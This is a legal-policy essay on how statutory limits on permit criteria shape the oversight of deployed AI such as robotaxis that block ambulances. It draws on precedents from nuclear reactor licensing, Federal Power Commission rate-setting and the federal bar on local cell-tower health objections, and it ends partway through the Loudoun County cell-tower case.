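# How legal limits on permit criteria affect the oversight of deployed AI

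## What a permit law tells a regulator to weigh

Many technologies need a government permit before they can reach the public. An energy company needs one to run a nuclear reactor, a phone company needs one to put up a mast, and in some American states a taxi company needs one to carry passengers in driverless cars. The statute behind a permit names the body that issues it and sets out, more or less precisely, the permit criteria, which are the matters the body must, may or must not weigh when it grants, conditions, suspends or refuses permission. An excluded harm is a real or alleged harm that the body is not allowed to weigh, or says it is not allowed to. Energy and telecommunications law has long dealt with such harms. They now matter to the oversight of artificial intelligence because AI systems operate on public streets under permits, and some of their failures are very different from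 the ones legislators had in mind.

A driverless taxi can injure nobody and still block an ambulance, as happened in Austin, Texas, on March 1, 2026. A car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, was on its way to a rider near the scene of a mass shooting when it stopped across a street in front of an ambulance. A police officer talked to the company through the car's speaker system, and after at least a minute the car drove off into a parking garage. A spokesperson for the county's emergency medical service told Axios, in *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), that the delay was brief and had no significant effect on patient care. The Austin Chronicle reported a messier account from the fire department, in which four or five Waymos were stacked up at one intersection with ambulances backing up behind them, and officers tried hand signals for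 several minutes without success.

No car hit anyone, but the lost time was a harm. Such delays usually have no consequences, but occasionally one leads to a death. A licensing body's power to address this harm depends on how the law leaves it out of the permit criteria.

### Four kinds of limit

The most direct kind of limit is an express bar, a statute that names a harm and forbids a body to regulate on that basis. In the ambulance case, it might read "no agency may refuse a permit on account of delay to emergency vehicles". American law has a similar bar for cell towers, which local governments may not reject over the health effects of radio emissions that meet federal limits. Under an express bar, the licensing body would have to set aside even strong evidence of the harm, such as video and time logs from the fire department. It would also have to be careful about citing related reasons,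 because refusing a permit over "traffic flow" a week after the incident would invite a lawsuit about its real motive.

Under a closed list, a regulator must grant a permit once the applicant meets the listed requirements. Such a list can limit how the regulator weighs a blocked ambulance without mentioning ambulances. If the list consists of insurance, a data recorder and a car capable of obeying traffic law, the blocked ambulance matters only so far as it bears on one of those items. It might bear on traffic law, because drivers have a duty to make way for ambulances. Legislators can also add requirements. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) described new Texas rules that require licensing and emergency response plans. The wording of such requirements matters, because if a company is required to have a plan, the agency can check for one, but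 a company whose plan works badly on the street may still have met the requirement.

Under divided jurisdiction, different bodies are responsible for different harms from one system. In California, for example, one agency regulates how a robotaxi drives and another regulates the taxi service, while cities run the fire engines and ambulances. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance, each body can do its own job properly and still leave that harm unaddressed. The vehicle agency looks at a car that stopped without hitting anything, the taxi agency looks at the service to passengers, and the city, whose ambulance is late, issues no permit. Cities tend to use whatever powers they have left. In July 2026, a San Francisco supervisor was pressing for city fines on companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for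 impeding emergency response* (2026).

Finally, a limit can be self-imposed, meaning that an agency sets it by its own rule or decision although its statute is broader. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that handles vehicle defects and recalls, has such a limit in its reporting rules. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. A company therefore does not have to report a car that blocks an ambulance if there is no impact, even if the patient dies on the way to hospital. The definition does include a vehicle that contributes to another vehicle's impact, so if the ambulance swerves round the stopped car, hits a lamp post and needs a tow truck, the company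 has five days to report the crash.

Congress did not draw that line, since the vehicle safety statute lets NHTSA demand reports from any person by general or special order. But in its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the definition and declined to add new types of report, partly because reports of near-misses without physical impact would burden companies. Six weeks later, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and called a vehicle that cannot safely interact with them "a danger to the general public".

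The two positions are compatible, because the reporting order leaves NHTSA free to consider incidents without a crash and to open investigations into them. A test of physical impact also has some merit, since it is objective and spares companies from judging how long a car must block an ambulance before the delay counts. But it leaves NHTSA without a regular count of blocked ambulances from the companies, so the agency has to learn about them from complaints and news stories.

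The kinds of limit also differ in who can lift them. NHTSA could change its definition by amending its own order, but only the legislature can change an express bar or a closed list in a statute.

### The stages of a permit

A limit may apply at one stage of a permit and not at another. The federal *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946 (National Archives text) defines licensing broadly, to include granting, conditioning, modifying, suspending and revoking a license. Data collection can come before all of these actions or continue alongside them.

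NHTSA's crash definition limits the data the agency collects. It leaves the agency's enforcement power intact but makes that power harder to use later, because the agency needs facts on record to act against a company, and there will be few about harms that nobody counts.

When a licensing body decides whether to grant a permit, the ambulance incident has not happened yet. The body has test results, the company's description of how its cars respond to a siren, and perhaps another city's experience. A law that stops it from weighing the harm at this stage therefore excludes a prediction. That may seem a small loss when the technology is new, but a larger one when the same company's cars have already blocked ambulances elsewhere.

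Setting permit conditions is probably the most useful stage for addressing a harm of this size. Few officials would refuse an entire taxi service over a delay of a minute or two, but they might well require a staffed phone line for the police, or a way to keep cars out of a street that the fire department has closed. An agency without power to attach such conditions can only grant or refuse a permit, and will mostly grant it. Rules about conduct on the road can serve a similar purpose, and they raise the question of how much harm is enough to warrant a penalty. California's rule of October 2026 penalizes companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). A delay of a minute or two in Austin would fall far below that threshold. In the San Francisco blackout of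 December 2025, a Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority.

Suspension comes after the event, when the evidence is best and the stakes for the company are highest. A federal agency must normally give a license holder written notice of the conduct at issue and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend. The National Archives' text has an exception for willful conduct and for cases in which public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. An official who reads that exception might conclude that blocked ambulances are always fair game, because public safety is at stake. But the exception only shortens the procedure. The agency still needs a ground for suspension, and the ground has to come from the permit law. (State agencies, which issue the robotaxi permits, follow their own states' procedural statutes.)

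### How courts police the limits

An agency that gets its criteria wrong can lose in court if someone with standing sues. In federal court, standing requires a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, traceable to the defendant, and likely to be redressed by a ruling. A company that has lost its permit meets this test easily. A patient whose ambulance came late would probably find it harder, because a past delay does not show that another is imminent. Courts may therefore be more likely to hear claims that an agency weighed too many factors than claims that it weighed too few.

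The general test for what an agency may weigh comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983). NHTSA had rescinded a requirement that new cars have passive restraints, such as airbags, which protect occupants without any action on their part. The Court found the rescission arbitrary and capricious, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Peck*, an appeals court restated the test as whether an agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider or entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem. An agency that does either acts arbitrarily.

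The same evidence of blocked ambulances can lead a regulator into opposite errors, depending on the statute. If the statute sets a closed list of criteria that omits emergency access, a regulator who refuses a permit because of blocked ambulances relies on a factor the legislature left out. A regulator with a general duty to protect public safety may instead ignore an important aspect of the problem by granting the permit without considering the fire department's many complaints.

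*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is the standard example of a case in which an agency may not weigh a factor at all. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air quality standards at the level necessary to protect public health, with an adequate margin of safety. Industry groups wanted EPA to consider compliance costs as well, but the Supreme Court ruled that it may consider only health factors. *Clean Air Is the Sky the Limit*, in Resources, notes that the ruling left in place a reading of the Act that was already decades old.

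The provision in Whitman did not mention cost, so the Court had to infer that EPA could not consider it. The Court reasoned that other parts of the same Act do require cost data, and that cost is only indirectly related to health but could easily cancel out a conclusion drawn from health effects. If Congress had wanted EPA to weigh cost, the Court concluded, it would have said so. A company could make the same argument about the ambulance if one chapter of a vehicle code mentions emergency access and the chapter on robotaxi permits does not, because the omission would look deliberate. But a short list of criteria does not always favor industry. Cost is a reason for less protection, so excluding it in Whitman kept the air standards stricter than they might otherwise have been.

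Six years later, EPA lost *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) for the opposite fault. A group of private organizations had petitioned it to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused because it thought it had no authority to do so, and that regulation would be unwise at that time even if it had. The Supreme Court rejected both grounds, five to four. It held that EPA had the authority because the Act defines an air pollutant as "any" air pollution agent, including any physical or chemical substance emitted into the air, and carbon dioxide is plainly such a substance. EPA had argued that regulation was unwise by pointing to voluntary government programs, the President's negotiations with developing countries, and the inefficiency of a piecemeal approach. Without calling these bad policy reasons, the majority said they had nothing to do with the question Congress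 had put to the agency, which was whether the gases contribute to air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger health or welfare.

In dissent, Justice Scalia (2007) reasonably objected that Congress had specified what EPA's judgment must be about once EPA makes one, but had put nothing in the statute about acceptable reasons for postponing it. On that view, statutory silence leaves an agency free, whereas in Whitman, an opinion Scalia also wrote, silence constrained the agency. The positions can be reconciled because Whitman concerned the content of a standard and the dissent concerned whether to start on one. Still, the two cases do not provide a fixed rule about what statutory silence means.

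The Massachusetts ruling also addressed divided jurisdiction. EPA had argued that limiting carbon dioxide from cars would in effect tighten mileage standards, which was the Department of Transportation's job. The Court answered that the two duties might overlap, but that this did not excuse EPA from its own. By the same logic, an agency with a broad safety mandate cannot dismiss the blocked ambulance as a matter for the city's fire department. However, the Court required EPA only to ground its reasons in the statute, not to regulate. In 2014 it added that the broad definition of a pollutant describes what EPA may consider regulating, and does not compel the agency to apply that definition in every permit program under the Act.

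### Harms the drafters never foresaw

Twentieth-century legislators did not write vehicle safety laws with driverless taxis blocking ambulances in mind. For forty years, federal courts handled such gaps under the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 decision. If a statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. They may find the agency's view persuasive, but it does not bind them, and the Court was especially firm that this applies to questions about the scope of an agency's own power.

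The Court also repeated that a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment, but its words can still apply to harms the drafters did not imagine. In the Massachusetts case, the majority accepted that the Congresses behind the Clean Air Act might not have appreciated that fossil fuels could warm the planet, but held that they had chosen broad language so that the Act would not become obsolete. Whether a permit law covers a harm from robotaxis therefore depends more on whether the legislature wrote a broad term such as "public safety" or a narrow one such as "collisions" than on whether any legislator pictured a robotaxi.

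Legislators sometimes deliberately give an agency discretion with words like "appropriate" or "reasonable", and Loper Bright leaves that discretion in place. If a statute allows "appropriate conditions" on a robotaxi permit, the court determines the limits of that phrase and checks that the agency reasoned its way to a decision within them. Within those limits, the agency may choose to consider how robotaxis affect ambulances.

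NHTSA's statutory purpose is to reduce "traffic accidents and deaths and injuries resulting from traffic accidents", which may not cover cars that stop in front of ambulances. A car that drives into a street full of firefighters creates a risk of an accident in the ordinary sense, but one that stands still and delays a heart patient's care by four minutes creates a risk of death that is not obviously from a traffic accident. If NHTSA ordered a recall because a company's cars block ambulances, and the company sued, a judge applying Chevron would have had to uphold NHTSA's broad reading if the statute was ambiguous and the reading permissible. After Loper Bright, the judge has to pick the better reading, and it is not clear which that is. NHTSA's view would carry some weight, but courts give most respect to interpretations that an agency adopted when the statute was new and has held ever since,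 and a reading prompted by robotaxis would be too recent to qualify.

The decision reduces regulators' power, but it also denies deference to an agency that claims its statute forbids it to consider a harm. It does not govern every robotaxi dispute, because it interprets the federal procedure act, and state courts reviewing state agencies follow their own states' rules on deference.

### Preemption and the regulatory gap

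When a permit law bars an agency from weighing a harm, another body may still regulate it. For example, a city may be able to fine a company for blocking ambulances even if the permit agency cannot consider that harm. If the law also stops the city from acting, the harm may go unaddressed.

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government displaces state or local law. In express preemption, the legislature writes the displacement into the statute, as Congress did when it barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services. Field preemption applies even without such wording, when the higher government has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for other rules. This is why states may not run their own registration schemes for foreign nationals. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both sets of rules, or when the lower rule obstructs the purpose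 of the higher one. For instance, a state cannot hold a generic drug maker liable for keeping a warning label that federal law forbade it to change. States can displace city law in much the same ways. NHTSA's May 2026 notice mentions an aim to supplant a "patchwork" of state laws on automated vehicles, but a policy goal has no preemptive force until it becomes binding law.

A regulatory gap arises only when one body may not weigh a harm and the law bars every other body from acting on it. The Massachusetts case came close to such a gap. The Court observed that the federal government had, in some circumstances, taken over the states' power to reduce emissions from cars. If EPA had been right that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, neither the states nor EPA could have acted in those circumstances. That was one reason the majority gave for letting Massachusetts sue.

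A gap in oversight can arise without anyone intending it. A legislature might write a closed list of criteria for robotaxi permits so that companies know where they stand, and in the same bill forbid cities to regulate robotaxis so that the rules do not change at every city limit. If the list omits delays to emergency vehicles, no state or local regulator can act when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. If a court then decides that federal vehicle safety law covers accidents but not delays, no federal regulator can act either. The legislature could close the gap by adding such delays to the list or by letting cities act, and a court could close it by reading the federal statute more broadly.

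This kind of gap differs from inaction, because an agency that could act on blocked ambulances but hasn't can change its mind under public pressure, and a court can sometimes make it explain itself. It also differs from a complete absence of law, because ordinary traffic rules may still apply. In its July letter, NHTSA reminded developers that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail. When a car has no driver, those penalties are a deterrent only where the law holds the company responsible for the car.

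## Power plants, nuclear reactors and harms outside the statute

American reactor licensing is a well-documented example of a harm excluded from permit decisions, with records from the courts, Congress and the licensing agency. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed private reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, weighed radiation danger but refused to consider how a reactor's warm water would affect a river. Congress responded with a law that required every federal agency to study environmental harm. Later cases showed that this duty leaves out a lot and requires agencies to do little about the harm they find.

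### Warm water at Vermont Yankee

In December 1966, a company set up by ten New England utilities applied to build the Vermont Yankee reactor at Vernon, Vermont, where the Connecticut River borders New Hampshire. The plant would take in river water for cooling and return it warmer. Vermont, New Hampshire and Massachusetts joined the licensing hearing, which opened in August 1967, to argue that the plant would damage the river unless it had cooling towers. They offered evidence that the warmer water would hold less oxygen, which would leave the river less able to absorb treated sewage. Their evidence also indicated that the warmer water could make fish spawn too early or keep migrating fish from reaching their spawning grounds upstream.

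The AEC's licensing board refused to admit this evidence, partly because the agency's own rules of practice put thermal effects outside its jurisdiction. On the fourth and last day of the hearing, the company announced that it would add cooling towers. The states' objections probably had some effect. But AEC staff reviewed the towers only for radiological safety, so nobody at the agency checked whether they would cool the water enough.

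The Atomic Energy Act refers repeatedly to the "health and safety of the public" without defining health or safety, and New Hampshire asked the court to give those words their ordinary meaning. In *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit found the idea tempting but ruled for the AEC. It concluded from the legislative history that Congress had been thinking only of radiation. The AEC had always confined itself to that danger, apparently without objection from the congressional committee that supervised it. Members of Congress had also recently proposed bills to make the AEC enforce thermal standards, but none had passed. The judges upheld the permit "with regret" and wrote of "a serious gap between the dangers of modern technology" and the protection the law gave.

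The failed bills are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1954, because legislators can drop a bill for lack of time as well as because they oppose it. The House manager cited lack of time when he did not accept a related water pollution amendment in 1968. The AEC's long-held position is a better argument. Even so, New Hampshire might have done better before the Supreme Court of 2007, which read broad wording more generously in the greenhouse gas case.

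The AEC had largely imposed the limit on itself by writing it into its own rules under a broadly worded statute. Once the First Circuit held that Congress had intended the limit, the AEC could not drop it just by changing those rules. The AEC pointed out that its permit did not excuse the company from obeying state authorities or the Federal Water Pollution Control Administration, both of which had jurisdiction over heated discharges. But the states wanted a decision at the construction permit stage, before the company had committed its money to a design. The judges agreed that waiting risked a later choice between harming the river and going without the electricity.

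### The repair and the AEC's reluctance

Congress changed the law within a year of the ruling by passing the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on January 1, 1970. It requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement of the likely damage and the alternatives before any major action that significantly affects the environment. The AEC issued a short policy statement that April and full rules in December. Opponents of the rules sued. Some of them were worried about a reactor under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland.

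On July 23, 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ordered the AEC to revise the rules in four respects. The rules let the AEC's hearing boards ignore environmental issues unless someone raised them. The judges thought it unrealistic to expect that an opponent with enough information, energy and money would always come forward. The rules also barred boards from considering environmental issues other than radiation in any hearing announced before March 4, 1971, fourteen months after NEPA took effect. The AEC defended this restriction by citing an urgent national need for power. The court accepted that urgency might justify a time limit in a particular case, but not a blanket ban.

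The AEC had also decided that if another agency certified that a plant met its environmental standards, that would settle the matter. The court objected that nobody would then consider whether the damage from pollution within those standards was worth accepting for the electricity, or whether a cheap change to the plant would avoid it. A water agency knows more about rivers than a nuclear agency does, but it checks only whether pollution stays below a limit.

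The fourth defect was that, for plants that already had construction permits, the AEC would write environmental reports but would not require changes based on them until the owner applied for an operating license. The judges noted that changes might by then cost so much that everyone would have to put up with the harm. They urged the AEC to consider halting construction during its reviews.

The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) described the ruling as notice to all federal agencies, not only the AEC, that NEPA would require major changes in how they made decisions. For each new plant, the AEC had to study a broad range of what Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) called "conventional" environmental consequences.

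Counting from August 1967, when the states' hearing opened, Congress took two years and five months to bind the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) by statute, and a court took almost four years to make the AEC comply properly. That is fairly quick for a change to the mandate of every federal agency, and the harm was still only predicted because the reactor was not yet running. But the change came too late to give the states what they had asked for. The AEC's *Final Environmental Statement* on Vermont Yankee, which described how the plant would draw water from Vernon Pond and return it, accompanied the operating license, years after the company had received its construction permit.

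Vermont, rather than the nuclear regulator, now controls the plant's heat discharges. The state issues discharge permits under a program that EPA approved, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, has explained. When conservation groups and the plant's later owner disagreed about how much heat the river could take, a state court, the Vermont Environmental Court, heard the dispute in *Entergy Nuclear/Vermont Yankee Thermal Discharge Permit Amendment*.

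### Job discrimination and the price of electricity

A dispute over the Federal Power Commission (FPC), which regulated interstate sales of electricity and gas, also concerned the meaning of a broad phrase. In 1972, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and other groups asked the FPC to require equal employment opportunity at the companies it regulated. The FPC replied that it had no such power, a common position at the time. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported in 1974 that only one of the five federal regulators it had examined, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had rules against job discrimination by its licensees.

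The NAACP argued more broadly that the statutes behind the FPC repeatedly mention the "public interest", and that ending discrimination is in the public interest. In *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court agreed that ending discrimination was important and that Congress could have given the FPC that job. But it held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the statute's purposes, which here were plentiful energy and reasonable prices. Under the NAACP's reading, the FPC would also have to hear complaints about unfair labor practices, because Congress had declared collective bargaining to be in the national interest too.

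The same harm can fall within one agency's "public interest" and outside another's, as the Court's comparison of the FPC with the FCC shows. The FCC has to ensure that programming reflects the tastes and viewpoints of minority groups, and the Court accepted that rules on hiring could serve that end. Nobody had argued that the FPC needed similar rules to keep energy plentiful and cheap.

The FPC could still consider discrimination in one way, through its duty to keep illegal or unnecessary costs out of customers' rates. If a utility refuses to promote a Black worker, pays someone else to do the job, and then loses a lawsuit and owes the first worker back pay, it has paid twice for the same work. The FPC should disallow the back pay when it sets rates, so that customers don't bear the cost. The Court limited this to costs that a court or a responsible agency had quantified. The appeals court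 had suggested a longer list, including the cost of boycotts and of inefficiency among demoralized workers, but Justice Powell wrote separately that nobody could measure those without speculation.

This route protects customers much better than it protects workers. A utility that discriminates and never loses a case has no back pay for the FPC to disallow, and if it underpays its minority workers, its rates may even be lower. Discrimination was still regulated after the ruling. Congress had outlawed it in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, eight years before the petition, and Chief Justice Burger pointed out that Congress had centralized responsibility in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. His worry about two agencies giving utilities conflicting orders was reasonable, but workers lost the help of a regulator that utilities had to deal with all the time.

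### Fear after Three Mile Island

By the end of the 1970s, NEPA had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a broad duty to study harms, and opponents of nuclear power tested how broad it was. On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had a serious accident. The other was shut down for refueling, and the NRC ordered the company to keep it shut until the agency had decided whether it could run safely. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), argued that a restart would itself harm people's health. Its members described anxiety and helplessness since the accident, and physical complaints such as skin rashes and aggravated ulcers. They also feared that businesses and professionals would avoid the area.

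The NRC decided not to take evidence on any of this. An appeals court ruled that NEPA required it to, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE* (1983). Everyone agreed that NEPA can cover effects on health, including psychological health. But the Court held that NEPA covers an effect only if it has a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. A restart would cause physical changes by releasing warm water and low-level radiation, and the NRC had studied these, along with what might happen in an accident. The residents' distress, however, came from the risk of an accident and their perception of that risk, and a risk is not itself a change in the physical environment.

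The severity of a harm did not affect whether NEPA required agencies to study it. The Court gave the example of strict federal rules that force hospitals to close. Many patients might die, but NEPA would not require a study of those deaths, because they would not result from a change in the physical environment. The justices also worried that agencies would have to hire psychiatric experts and distinguish people made ill by fear from people who only opposed the decision. That would be difficult, although doctors can confirm some physical illnesses, such as ulcers. Dougherty (1983), who argued that NEPA gives health issues the highest priority, still found little fault with the result, but thought the opinion left some questions unresolved.

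The Court decided only that the NRC did not need to consider the residents' distress, without saying that it was forbidden to. The appeals court had ruled that the Atomic Energy Act did not require it either, and nobody asked the Supreme Court to review that point. Excluding distress was therefore much closer to a choice by the agency than the exclusion at Vermont Yankee was after 1969. The practical result for residents was similar. Four years after the accident, no ruling obliged anyone to weigh their distress, and the Court referred people with policy objections to the political process.

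### California's economic reason

One day after the PANE decision, the Court decided a case that showed how a government can act on a problem for one reason when the law forbids it to act for another. Nuclear plants produce spent fuel that stays radioactive for thousands of years, and the country had no permanent place to put it. In 1976, California barred its energy commission from certifying new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of the fuel. Two utilities sued in 1978, arguing that federal law preempted the moratorium.

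In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Court held that the federal government occupies the whole field of nuclear safety, apart from some limited powers it has given to the states. A moratorium based on safety would therefore have been invalid. But states kept their traditional control over whether a new power plant is needed and what it will cost, and the NRC does not judge whether a reactor makes economic sense. The Court thought it "almost inconceivable" that Congress would have left nobody in charge of that question. (The First Circuit in 1969 had been readier to believe in such a gap.)

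California said that its reason was economic. Without a disposal site, spent fuel would fill the storage pools at reactors, and a plant with a full pool might have to shut down. The utilities had some grounds to doubt this explanation, because the legislature had passed the moratorium as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure with a similar ban whose text explicitly cited harm to the land and people of California. Voters rejected that measure. The Court nevertheless accepted the state's explanation. It said that legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and that California could in any case have stopped new reactors one at a time on economic grounds. Tarlock (1983) approved of the outcome but criticized the Court for giving little useful guidance on preemption.

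In both this case and the NAACP's, a body could consider the economic cost of a harm even when the harm itself was outside its remit. The Court was much stricter with the FPC, which could count only costs that someone had already quantified, than with California, which had only to give an economic purpose. This difference makes sense because a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, whereas a state has general powers except where federal law has displaced them.

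### A duty to study and a power to refuse

NEPA closed the gap at Vermont Yankee by requiring the AEC to study environmental damage. Two later decisions make it doubtful that a legislature can repair every narrow mandate this way.

The first case concerned Mexican trucks. The President had lifted a moratorium on their operating in the United States, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration wrote the safety rules for them. Opponents wanted the agency to prepare a full study of the trucks' environmental effects. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court held that it did not have to, because it had no power to keep the trucks out, whatever a study found. As FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Decision to Let Mexican Trucks Roll* explained, the case depended largely on whose action had caused the effects, because NEPA does not apply to the President, who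 did have the power to keep the trucks out.

In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen*, the Court tied the public's interest in information to the public's role in the agency's decision. If the agency has no decision to make about the trucks, the public has nothing to take part in, even if a study might still have been useful to voters or to a future President.

In the second case, decided in May 2025, the agency did have a decision to make. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, and the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Board's study had not looked closely enough at the drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, it held that NEPA did not require the Board to consider the effects of projects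 separate in time or place from the railway. It also told courts to defer to an agency's choices about how far a study should go. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* quoted the Court's description of NEPA as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", and noted that a project does not always lose its approval because of a defective study, even while the agency redoes the work.

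Even when a harm falls squarely within an agency's duty and the study finds that it is serious, the agency may still be free to grant the permit. In 1971, the D.C. Circuit read NEPA broadly, as making environmental protection part of the AEC's own mandate, and the AEC's new rules allowed it to deny a license or attach conditions on environmental grounds. But the same court said that judges probably could not overturn the AEC's final weighing of environmental harm against a plant's benefits unless it was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight. The AEC could find that a reactor would badly damage a fishery, conclude in good faith that the electricity was worth it, and license the plant.

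The Water Quality Improvement Act of 1970, by contrast, prohibited federal agencies from licensing a plant that discharged pollution into navigable waters unless the appropriate authority certified that the plant would meet water quality standards. A state could block the license by withholding its certificate, without weighing the plant's benefits. The Act protected rivers only from pollution that violated the standards, while NEPA covered damage from pollution that met them but left the agency free to accept that damage. For that reason, the D.C. Circuit wanted the AEC to apply both laws.

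A study can still change a decision if someone has the legal power to act on the findings. Officials may act on what they learn, and opponents can use the findings to press for conditions. A legislature that wants a licensing agency to prevent a harm has to give it that power explicitly. If the legislature adds only a general duty to study, an agency that cannot refuse the permit may be able to argue, as the truck safety agency did, that it does not need to do the study either.

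## Cell towers and the health effects that towns may not consider

Since 1996, Congress has expressly barred towns from refusing a cell tower over the health effects of its radio waves. In the reactor cases, by contrast, courts had to infer from broad phrases which harms Congress had excluded. The cell tower bar has been in place long enough to show what officials do when they may not act on a worry that keeps coming up at their hearings, and how the federal agency with authority over the harm has used it.

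### What towns keep and what they lose

An early draft of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 would have displaced local zoning of cell towers, according to vLex's *Regulation of Wireless Communications Facilities Siting*. The final version of Section 704, now part of the U.S. Code's section on *Mobile services*, preserves state and local authority over the placement, construction and modification of wireless facilities, but limits it. A local government may not unreasonably discriminate between competing companies or effectively prohibit wireless service. It must decide within a reasonable time, and if it refuses a tower, it must do so in writing, with substantial evidence in a written record.

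The bar on considering health effects is in clause (iv) of 47 U.S.C. 332(c)(7)(B), which forbids state and local governments to regulate towers "on the basis of the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" if the towers comply with the FCC's emission rules. A tower that broke those rules would lose this protection, but towns can probably rarely use the exception. Under the FCC's 1996 rules, an antenna on a tower ten meters or more above the ground did not need a routine environmental assessment, because the FCC's worst-case analysis put public exposure many times below the limits. The company still had to comply, and anyone could ask the FCC to review a particular site.

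A company that thinks a town has broken any of these rules can sue within 30 days, and the court must hear the case quickly. If the complaint is about emissions, the company can also petition the FCC.

The bar applies when a company wants to build or alter a tower. Earlier drafts of the clause also mentioned operating one, but the final text does not, so opponents argued that towns could regulate emissions once a tower was running. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Cellular Phone Taskforce v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000). It noted that the Act preserves local power only over placement, construction and modification, so leaving "operation" out of the clause did not let towns regulate it. The court also deferred to the FCC's reading, as the Chevron doctrine then required.

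### Whether "environmental" includes health

Clause (iv) does not mention health. Opponents of towers have argued that "environmental effects" means effects on nature, which would leave towns free to consider effects on people. The Second Circuit described the clause as covering health but did not discuss the wording. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2000) records that the losing side raised the point in its appeal to the Supreme Court. The Court declined to hear the case.

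Residents of Santa Fe, New Mexico, tried again, suing the city, the state's attorney general and the United States over injuries they said wireless facilities had already caused them. A federal district court dismissed their claims. It read "environmental effects" to include effects on human health, relying on several earlier rulings and on a dictionary definition that includes disturbance of the biological components of the environment. In March 2021, the Tenth Circuit largely affirmed the dismissal but did not settle what the phrase means. When the residents petitioned the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice argued in the *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2022) that the ordinary meaning of "environment" applies and includes health, because this statute, unlike some others, does not define the word narrowly. The Court declined to hear this case too.

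The government's reading is probably right. It would be odd for Congress to forbid towns to consider a tower's effect on birds but let them consider its effect on children, which people raise more often at zoning hearings. In the greenhouse gas case, a broad reading of "air pollutant" gave EPA more power. Here a broad reading gives towns less, because an express bar stops them from acting on any harm the term covers.

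The Santa Fe residents also claimed that the bar violated due process by preventing stricter local rules. The Tenth Circuit held that they lacked standing for this claim because they had not plausibly alleged that the city or the state would regulate emissions more strictly without the bar. Removing a legal limit does not help much if the government it restrains does not want to act. New Mexico had exempted antennas in public rights of way from land-use review in 2018, and Santa Fe had repealed many of its own notice and hearing requirements.

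### The silo and the bell tower

To fill gaps in its coverage in Loudoun County, Virginia, T-Mobile proposed hiding one antenna in a fake farm silo in Lovettsville and another in a fake bell tower beside a church in Sterling. The county's Planning Commission approved both, but the Board of Supervisors refused them in October 2011. The refusals led to *T-Mobile Northeast LLC v. The Loudoun County Board of Supervisors* (2014), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit had to decide what happens when a board has both lawful and unlawful reasons for the same decision.

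T-Mobile had cut the height of the silo from 125 feet to 100 and then to 90, but residents still disliked how it looked. They also worried about radiation, and one mother told the board that the radiation would affect her two boys. At a later hearing, Supervisor York doubted that the board could consider health, then asked whether a tower with five companies' antennas would have more impact than a tower with one company's.

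By the October meeting, the board had a motion to refuse the silo over its appearance and the availability of other sites. Supervisor Miller asked his colleagues to add "negative environmental impact" as a further reason. He acknowledged that federal law prohibited this and said he wanted a court to decide whether local governments had the right to consider the issue. He said that governments all over the country "lie" by refusing towers because of radiation and citing a reason from "the legal list" instead. The board accepted his amendment, refused the silo by seven votes to two, and included the new reason in its written decision.

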